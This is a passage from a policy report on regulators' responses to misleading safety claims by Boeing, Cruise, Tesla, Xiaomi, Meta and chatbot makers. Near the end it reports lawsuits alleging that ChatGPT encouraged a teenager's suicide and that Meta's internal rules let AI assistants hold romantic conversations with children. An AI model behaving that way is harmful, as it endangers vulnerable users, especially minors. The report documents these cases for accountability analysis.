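| Left MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Manuals must describe any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, and explain what to do if it fails |
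| Did not disclose the ten-second test | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any failure that they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic |
| Left FAA officials unaware of the 2016 redesign | Manufacturers must disclose changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted |
| Presented MCAS as part of an existing system | Manufacturers changing an approved design must list all known new and altered systems in one document at the start |
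| Delivered aircraft with a broken alert | Manufacturers may not submit an aircraft for approval if it departs from the certified design |
| Promised Southwest a discount tied to training | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training |

The disclosure duties apply even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the company, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy them by telling only its own certification unit.

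Congress kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve or reject each person a manufacturer nominates to its unit, and must assign its own safety advisers to units at large manufacturers. It may not delegate certain safety findings until it checks the assumptions about how pilots will react. Supervisors who harass or threaten unit members break the law, and AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* notes that they can face civil penalties. Congress also repealed two of the 2018 provisions that promoted faster certification.

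The act protects employees of manufacturers and their suppliers from dismissal or other discrimination for reporting safety violations, unless they deliberately caused the violation. Manufacturers must also set up confidential reporting systems and send summaries of the reports to the FAA at least twice a year.

The penalties are modest. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, about the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on one aircraft. An individual who knowingly makes a false statement for a manufacturer can be fined and must lose any airline pilot's licence they hold. For a company selling hundreds of aircraft, the FAA's existing power to refuse or revoke a design's certificate is a much greater threat.

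### Did the deaths or the deception produce the law?

Elias, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes the changes as "instigated by two crashes", and the timing supports him. By mid-November 2018, pilots and the FAA knew that Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, yet the aircraft kept flying for another four months. Without the second crash, the FAA might have accepted a software update and taken no further action.

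The deaths explain only part of the act. After an honest design error, Congress might have required better cockpit alerts, more realistic assumptions about pilots and more research on automation, all of which it did. But it would have had little reason to ban training discounts or to fine companies for hiding test results. In one case the link to the investigation is explicit. In September 2020 the House committee's staff wrote that Boeing's silence about the ten-second test "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement", and Congress enacted one three months later. Most likely, the deaths created the pressure for a law and the evidence of concealment shaped much of its content.

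The FAA's response to the broken sensor alert suggests how little might have happened without the crashes. Boeing publicly acknowledged the fault in May 2019, and the FAA confirmed that every MAX should have had a working alert but did not consider the alert necessary for safety. When the committee's staff published their findings 16 months later, they knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing over the fault.

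### The retreat of December 2022

Congress had decided that from 27 December 2022 the FAA could not certify a new airliner design unless its cockpit alerting system ranked warnings by urgency and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without such a system, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The FAA was not going to certify two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before that date.

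Boeing lobbied for a change, according to Travel Weekly's *Omnibus bill includes fast-track certification of Boeing 737 Max aircraft*. American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022) noted that Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two models and had reportedly threatened to cancel both models if the deadline stood. Congress put an exemption into a $1.7 trillion spending bill, which became law two days after the deadline.

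The change fits the theory that regulation loosens as public attention fades, but Congress required safety improvements in return. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) reports that Boeing must fit specific improvements across the MAX fleet within three years of the MAX 10's certification, at no cost to airlines. They include switches for silencing a false stall warning, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. The original deadline applied only to designs not yet certified, so the replacement requirement covers more aircraft.

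Congress did not change the disclosure duties. They cost a manufacturer far less than a new cockpit system, and no company could easily argue in public against disclosing catastrophic test results. But the FAA was slow to implement the act. Congress had given it 30 days to appoint an expert panel on delegated certification, and it took two years, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all. The agency was still consulting on how companies should disclose safety-critical information eight months after Congress had dropped the alert deadline.

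### The door-plug failure and the end of the criminal case

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel during repairs and put it back without its four bolts. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and later capped MAX production. It acted much faster than it had after the Lion Air crash, which is consistent with officials no longer giving Boeing the benefit of the doubt.

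The 2020 act dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, whereas this was a manufacturing failure. Boeing had also been warned about its Renton factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". The House committee published his account in 2020.

Congress renewed parts of the act in 2024 and added yearly training for the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, according to FAA testimony. The House had passed its version of the bill in July 2023, before the door plug blowout, so the legislation was not simply a response to that accident.

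The deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire two days after the door-plug failure. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached it by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department instead reached an agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion but spared it a conviction. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, over the objections of victims' relatives. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but said he had no power to refuse.

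The FAA also began to return delegated work to Boeing. In 2019 the agency had taken back the job of issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. In March 2025 it still described its policy as "delegating less responsibility to manufacturers", and that July Elias and Tang (2025) listed the certification reforms among the matters Congress might want to examine. But the FAA also renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025, and from late September it let the company issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

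## Automated driving: Cruise, Tesla and Xiaomi

Congress passed a law 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. Regulators of automated driving have sometimes acted much faster. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. In April 2025, a Chinese ministry restricted the advertising of driver assistance 18 days after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car. But California took more than three years to decide a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Most of the difference in speed comes from the powers each authority had.

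Cruise ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, whereas Tesla and Xiaomi sold driver assistance (Level 2 automation), which steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. A misleading claim about driver assistance can be dangerous in itself, because drivers who believe that the car drives itself may stop watching the road.

### What Cruise told regulators

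At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began pulling over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

The fullest account of what Cruise's staff knew is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

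Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong. At 3:45 am, an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved again. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, including some who gave the briefings. Cruise never corrected what it had told reporters, so an honest mistake became a misleading claim within hours.

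What Cruise disclosed on 3 October depended on the audience:

| Audience | Video | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | Playback stopped at the impact; Cruise sent the full video later that day | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise says it played the full video; the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | No |
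| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | Cruise's employee says he offered to show it; the CPUC's analyst recalls no offer | No |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Full video, played several times | Yes, when officials asked |
| Reporters | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | No |

Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff planned to play the video for the officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions, so the officials would ask only about what they noticed. Some employees later recalled hearing that a colleague had left the DMV meeting relieved, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

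There is also evidence of good faith. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to the city agencies. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video ten days later, an official reportedly complained that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view, which suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the full recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The lawyers also considered the argument over which video played "beside the point", since nobody had told the DMV that the car dragged a woman 20 feet. They were right, because a regulator should not have to spot the worst moment of an accident on a poor video link.

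### Why the suspension took 22 days

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for the full footage from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version that left out the angles that most clearly showed the impact and the dragging. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 16 October officials from the DMV and the highway patrol accused Cruise of misleading them. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after it received the full video.

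The California DMV (2023) gave two grounds for its order. First, the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians. Second, Cruise had failed to disclose the manoeuvre, and the DMV said this had hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles and had put the public at risk. The DMV therefore treated the misleading omission as a safety problem in its own right.

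The order does not show which ground for suspension mattered more. The fault was serious enough for Cruise to recall 950 vehicles in November, and the DMV might well have suspended Cruise for it even if the company had been candid. But the DMV's anger in the days before the order was about the video. A political consultant warned Cruise on 23 October that officials believed they had not seen all of it. With more trust on both sides, Cruise might have been able to negotiate a voluntary pause while it fixed the software.

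The DMV could suspend Cruise so quickly because the company needed a permit to run driverless cars in California, and the DMV could withdraw it without first proving its case. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but doing so would not have paused the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that a suspension has no set length. To return, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems, and the DMV asked, among other things, why the company had not shared complete footage at first. Every week of delay cost Cruise money, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

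The danger of this power is that an agency may close a business on a mistaken view of the facts before holding a hearing. The agency based its action against Cruise on two claims. Whether Cruise showed only partial footage is still in dispute, but Cruise agreed that its staff had said nothing about the dragging.

### The fines that followed

Three other authorities penalised Cruise over the next 13 months:

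| Date | Authority and measure | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC settlement | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist (2024).

In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for giving incomplete information and for "misleading public comments" about its dealings with the commission. On the day of the suspension, Cruise had written in a blog post that it had proactively shared information, including the full video, with all its regulators. It had not given the CPUC the video until 19 October, in response to a formal request. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, and the CPUC asked why it should not pay more. The final amount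 was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The CPUC turned down calls for an independent investigation, so its main account of Cruise's conduct was the report that Cruise had paid for.

NHTSA's case concerned two written reports. Its rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, first within one day and again on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of both reports. Quinn Emanuel traced the second omission to a paralegal, who had asked colleagues for news about the incident or the pedestrian's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in a third report a month after the crash, at GM's urging.

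NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise had to state which measures it used to judge whether its cars were safe, and what results would lead it to reduce operations. These requirements were to last two years, with a possible third. They applied only to Cruise, but they went further than most rules for AI developers because they made the company show how it reached its conclusions about safety.

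The criminal case is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what individual employees were thinking, but it does show the limits of an internal inquiry as evidence.

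The permit suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city and cut much of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months into NHTSA's two-year order, so the agency had little left to supervise.

### Tesla's names for driver assistance

Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Both names refer to Level 2 systems that need the driver's constant attention. From May 2021, Tesla's website also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's DMV opened an investigation that year. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading consumers (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025) and sought action against the company's licences to make and sell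 cars. The DMV's own statements date the accusations to November 2023, which probably refers to an amended version.

A California law passed in 2022 and in force since January 2023 forbids carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself. It also requires them to tell buyers clearly what the feature can and cannot do. A state senator introduced the bill in February 2022, months before the DMV filed its accusations, so legislators were responding to Tesla's marketing, not to the DMV's case. The law had no quick effect on Tesla, which continued to sell "Full Self-Driving Capability" after it took effect. The DMV pursued its case under older rules on false advertising.

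Tesla's main defence was that it had "clearly and consistently" told drivers that its systems need supervision. It also argued that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal. WardsAuto reported that Tesla also called the wording "aspirational", said California had implicitly approved the names by allowing them for years, and argued that an order to drop them would infringe its right to free speech.

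Tesla's warnings were real, but they matter more to someone driving the car than to someone deciding whether to buy it. Under deception law, accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. The defence is also stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". Pilots supervise an aircraft's autopilot, so "Autopilot" can be read as a promise of help, whereas "Full Self-Driving" has no ordinary meaning that includes a human driver.

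The administrative law judge who heard the case drew a similar distinction. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, a strongly critical article on a trade site, quotes her as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". A survey Tesla commissioned for its defence found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

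Tesla's argument that the state tolerated the names is more awkward for the DMV, although it does not make the names accurate. The DMV said in 2026 that false claims about what a vehicle can do "endanger lives", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the names alone for years.

### Why the Tesla case took so long

The DMV could suspend Tesla's licences only after proving its case, whereas it suspended Cruise first and any hearing would have come later. The judge in the Tesla case refused the company's motion to dismiss in June 2024, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and proposed a decision in November. Tesla could keep selling cars throughout, so the delay did it little harm.

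The delay had other causes. Cruise's omission concerned one event that was captured on video, whereas the Tesla case depended on what ordinary buyers understand by a name, and experts can disagree and survey results can differ on that. The penalty would also have stopped a large carmaker's sales across the state, which gave the DMV reason to be careful. Federal inquiries into crashes involving Tesla's systems were slow as well. In late 2023 the head of NHTSA and the transport secretary were declining to discuss how long the inquiries were taking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

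The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV announced on 16 December that it had accepted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. The DMV's director said he wanted to give the company "one more chance".

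Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It now stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and on 17 February 2026 California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that there would be no suspension. In the same statement, the DMV said California has "zero tolerance" for misleading advertising that puts safety at risk, although the case ended without a fine or suspension. Tesla had defended the "Autopilot" name for years, but dropped it within about two months of a credible threat to its licence.

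The DMV gave Tesla's advertising, not any crash, as its only reason for acting. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive safely without a human.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. Californian buyers accuse Tesla of falsely claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they had not shown that all of them saw the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. Regulators do not have to trace who saw an advertisement, so public enforcement matters more for this kind of claim. People hurt in crashes may be in a stronger position than buyers. In February 2026 a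 judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Electrek.

### Xiaomi and China's advertising curbs

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it reached a stretch where roadworks had closed the lane. The system detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit the barrier seconds later at about 97 km/h. Unlike in the other two cases, the doubtful claim was less a particular statement by the company than a term used across the industry, as Chinese carmakers competed to sell Level 2 systems as "smart driving".

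On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned industry representatives. According to its public summary, the ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance systems thoroughly, explain their limits and avoid exaggerated or false advertising. Reuters, citing a transcript of the meeting, reported that the ministry had also banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for such systems and restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers.

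According to the summary, the instructions were meant to carry out a notice on driver assistance and software updates that the ministry and China's market regulator had issued in February, a month before the crash. The summary did not give the deaths as the reason. Officially, then, the ministry was acting on claims and on road safety in general. The February notice shows that it was already moving towards stricter control, but the crash very likely explains why it acted so firmly in April.

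The ministry could act quickly because it must approve each car model before a company can sell it in China. A carmaker that expects to need approval for its next model has little reason to argue over a word. The ministry did not have to prove to a judge that "smart driving" misleads people, and nobody could raise the free speech defence that Tesla used in California. This faster process left a thin public record. The ministry published little more than its conclusions, whereas outsiders can read the Californian findings on Tesla and judge the reasoning.

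Binding technical rules took longer. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update because their motorway assistance might fail to recognise a hazard or warn the driver in extreme conditions. That month the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned for 2027. Under the draft, cars would have to monitor whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the systems would have to pass safety tests. A separate standard, also due to apply from 2027, requires door handles that people can open mechanically after a crash.

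The standards address the danger more directly than the advertising curbs do. A driver may trust a system too much because it has worked well for months, even if its name doesn't overstate what it can do. A car that checks whether its driver is watching the road offers some protection against too much trust, whatever the cause.

### General rules since 2023

California has mostly tightened its rules for driverless vehicles since the Cruise suspension. A law signed in September 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. The DMV's revised regulations, first published as a draft in April 2025, require companies to report more about system failures and stranded vehicles. They also allow the agency to limit a fleet's size, speed or area of operation instead of suspending the permit. Officials can more easily use a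 lighter penalty early, but they may also settle for one when a company has misled them. The draft loosened the rules in one respect, by opening California's roads to heavy driverless lorries.

Federal crash reporting requirements, by contrast, became less strict. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five, as part of a programme to reduce burdens on the industry. It stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes when towing was the only reporting trigger. It also set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes involving driverless cars.

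The longer deadline is probably harmless. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report, so Cruise did not omit it for lack of time. The narrower reporting duty for driver-assistance systems matters more, because crash reports are one of the few ways outsiders can check what carmakers say about these systems. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving, including cases in which cars ran red lights. The agency will find it harder to notice such a pattern if companies have to report fewer crashes.

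## Claims that products are safe for children: from Meta to chatbots

The United States does not require a permit to run a social network or a chatbot, so officials could not suspend Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as California suspended Cruise, and had to sue instead. Most states sued in October 2023, 25 months after a former employee's documents cast doubt on Meta's statements about Instagram and teenagers, and Meta settled in August 2026. Several states are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT under the deception laws used against Meta. A jury in New Mexico has found that Meta broke such a law, but no court has yet decided the states' claims against OpenAI.

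### What Meta said and what its research showed

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (which renamed itself Meta that October), told a House committee that, according to research he had seen, connecting with people through social apps can be good for mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably small. In August Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked the company for its own findings, but it replied without providing them.

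Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left Facebook in spring 2021, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 14 September the Journal reported that the company's researchers had told colleagues in 2019 that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In another of the company's studies, among teenage users who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

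Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, struggling girls more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. These are fair points, and survey answers cannot establish that an app caused anyone's illness. But deception law concerns whether a company misled people. Zuckerberg's statement was literally true, and the company kept unfavourable findings from the people who were asking. The documents are therefore better evidence of a misleading omission than of harm.

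The states later made a similar argument about statistics. Meta regularly published the "prevalence" of harmful content, meaning the share of all views in which such content appeared. The court heard in 2026 that internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged, according to Michigan Public (2026). Both sets of figures can be accurate. Suppose that one view in 2,000 shows something harmful and that a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one harmful post that week is then:

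1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

A company that publishes only the first number can call harmful content extremely rare while two in five teenagers see some every week. (The calculation assumes that harmful posts are spread evenly. If an algorithm concentrates them, fewer teenagers see any, but those who do see many more.)

At the trial, the states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts teenagers to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting it even though few teenagers had turned it on.

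### Why Congress stalled and the states sued

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour among minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never put it to a vote and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

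Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups and Republican leaders in the House also opposed it. The civil liberties groups argued that platforms would delete lawful posts about sexuality or mental health to avoid liability, while the Republican leaders feared that officials would use the duty against conservative speech. Both objected to letting the government decide what is harmful for children to read. A 2022 California law regulating the design of online services for children met the same objection in court, and a federal judge blocked it on free speech grounds a year later, before it took effect.

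A deception suit largely avoids this problem. An attorney general has to prove only that the company misled the public about its own product, and does not have to define which posts harm children. A deception claim is also less likely to be barred by section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In October 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the states' case against Meta, held that section 230 barred some of their claims about the design of its apps, but she let the deception claims go ahead.

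The attorneys general had criticized Facebook before Haugen came forward. In May 2021, 44 of them urged it to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. They announced an investigation in November, two months after the Journal's report, and 42 of them sued in 2023. Haugen's documents showed investigators what to ask for and made a deception claim much easier to plead, but they probably did not create the states' interest.

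### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta separately, arguing that the company told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew otherwise. In 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

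The verdict matters because a jury decided the question of deception, while the larger group of states never obtained a court decision on it. The award was also larger relative to population, at roughly $440 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million or so residents, compared with at most about $53 per resident for California and Maryland, which settled. The settling states gave up the chance of a larger award in return for changes to Meta's apps and payments that the company cannot appeal.

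### The settlement reported at $18 billion

The multistate case also nearly ended in a verdict. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide it without a trial, because the parties disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of users under 13. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she did rule that, if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met its requirements for parental notice and consent. The trial began on 18 August. The parties filed a settlement early on 26 August, and she approved it within hours.

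Some of the terms become stricter if other social media companies accept similar ones:

| Term | Now | If other platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the multistate group over ten years | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

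The payment figures come from Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The limits come from two announcements, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). As Maryland describes the limits, a teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them after the limit drops.

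According to California, only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. Meta must also:

- stop notifications to teenagers overnight and during school hours
- hide the number of likes from them and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- detect users under 18 and remove those under 13
- respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- give an independent auditor broad access to information, and let the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general
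- make no further false or misleading statements about its safety features

Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) reports $18 billion as a maximum. This is more than the multistate total, and the difference seems to be Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. New Mexico and Florida did not join the multistate settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the amount "peanuts", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, which gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion.

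On that figure, the guaranteed $12.19 billion equals about 22 days of revenue. If Meta pays it in ten equal yearly instalments, it is worth about $9.4 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. At trial, four states had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, along with changes to the platforms (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). They had no assurance of winning anything close to that, so the $200 billion is better read as their opening position than as a measure of what they gave up by settling.

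The judgment is binding, but most of its effects are still to come. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), it took effect in late August and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, so the deadline is about the end of February 2027. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would get around the controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them. According to the Daily Journal, she also doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, since the other companies are not parties to the case. The states replied that they are suing some of those companies and pursuing legislation.

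The settlement also ended the states' remaining claims over Cambridge Analytica, more than eight years after newspapers exposed that affair.

### The first chatbot cases

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters played by a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of these characters. She alleged, among other things, that the company had presented the app as suitable for children as young as 12. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other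 families, so no court decided whether anyone had been misled.

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their son had died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which they allege encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The admission is valuable because a brief test by a parent or journalist would miss this fault.

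Between these two suits, on 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards allowed its AI assistants to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and said it had removed them after Reuters asked. Parents had no reason to suspect such a rule from Meta's public assurances, and nobody outside the company could have found it in the published policies.

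Officials responded within weeks. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, citing the Meta document, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). On 11 September, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children. It also asked how they make money from keeping users engaged, what they tell parents about risks and how they enforce age limits. It accused none of them of breaking the law. The FTC's separate demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 concern the conduct of AI agents.

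The letter and the orders came quickly because neither the attorneys general nor the FTC had to prove anything, and neither step required a company to change its products.

### California's companion chatbot law

California passed the first binding rule of this episode. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that offer companion chatbots, meaning systems designed to give humanlike responses and meet a user's social needs. They must:

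- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
- keep a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the protocol
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct
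- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- report each year, from July 2027, on how often they referred users to crisis services

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law came just under a year after Garcia's suit. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Meta document and the Raine case became public only weeks before the final votes, so they cannot explain why the bill was introduced, but they may have helped it pass. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought the stricter bill might amount to a ban on minors using them.

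SB 243 is a modest law that does not require an outside audit. Most of its duties towards minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out. The duty to publish a protocol may prove the most useful part, because an attorney general could use deception law against a company that publishes specific steps and does not follow them.

### The states turn to OpenAI

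In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote again, this time to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. They asked for better quality control and other safeguards for chatbot users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), but the letter had no legal force. In January Kentucky sued Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the complaint as a template other states could adapt to their own consumer protection laws.

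On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking to hold him personally liable. Florida prosecutors had recently opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

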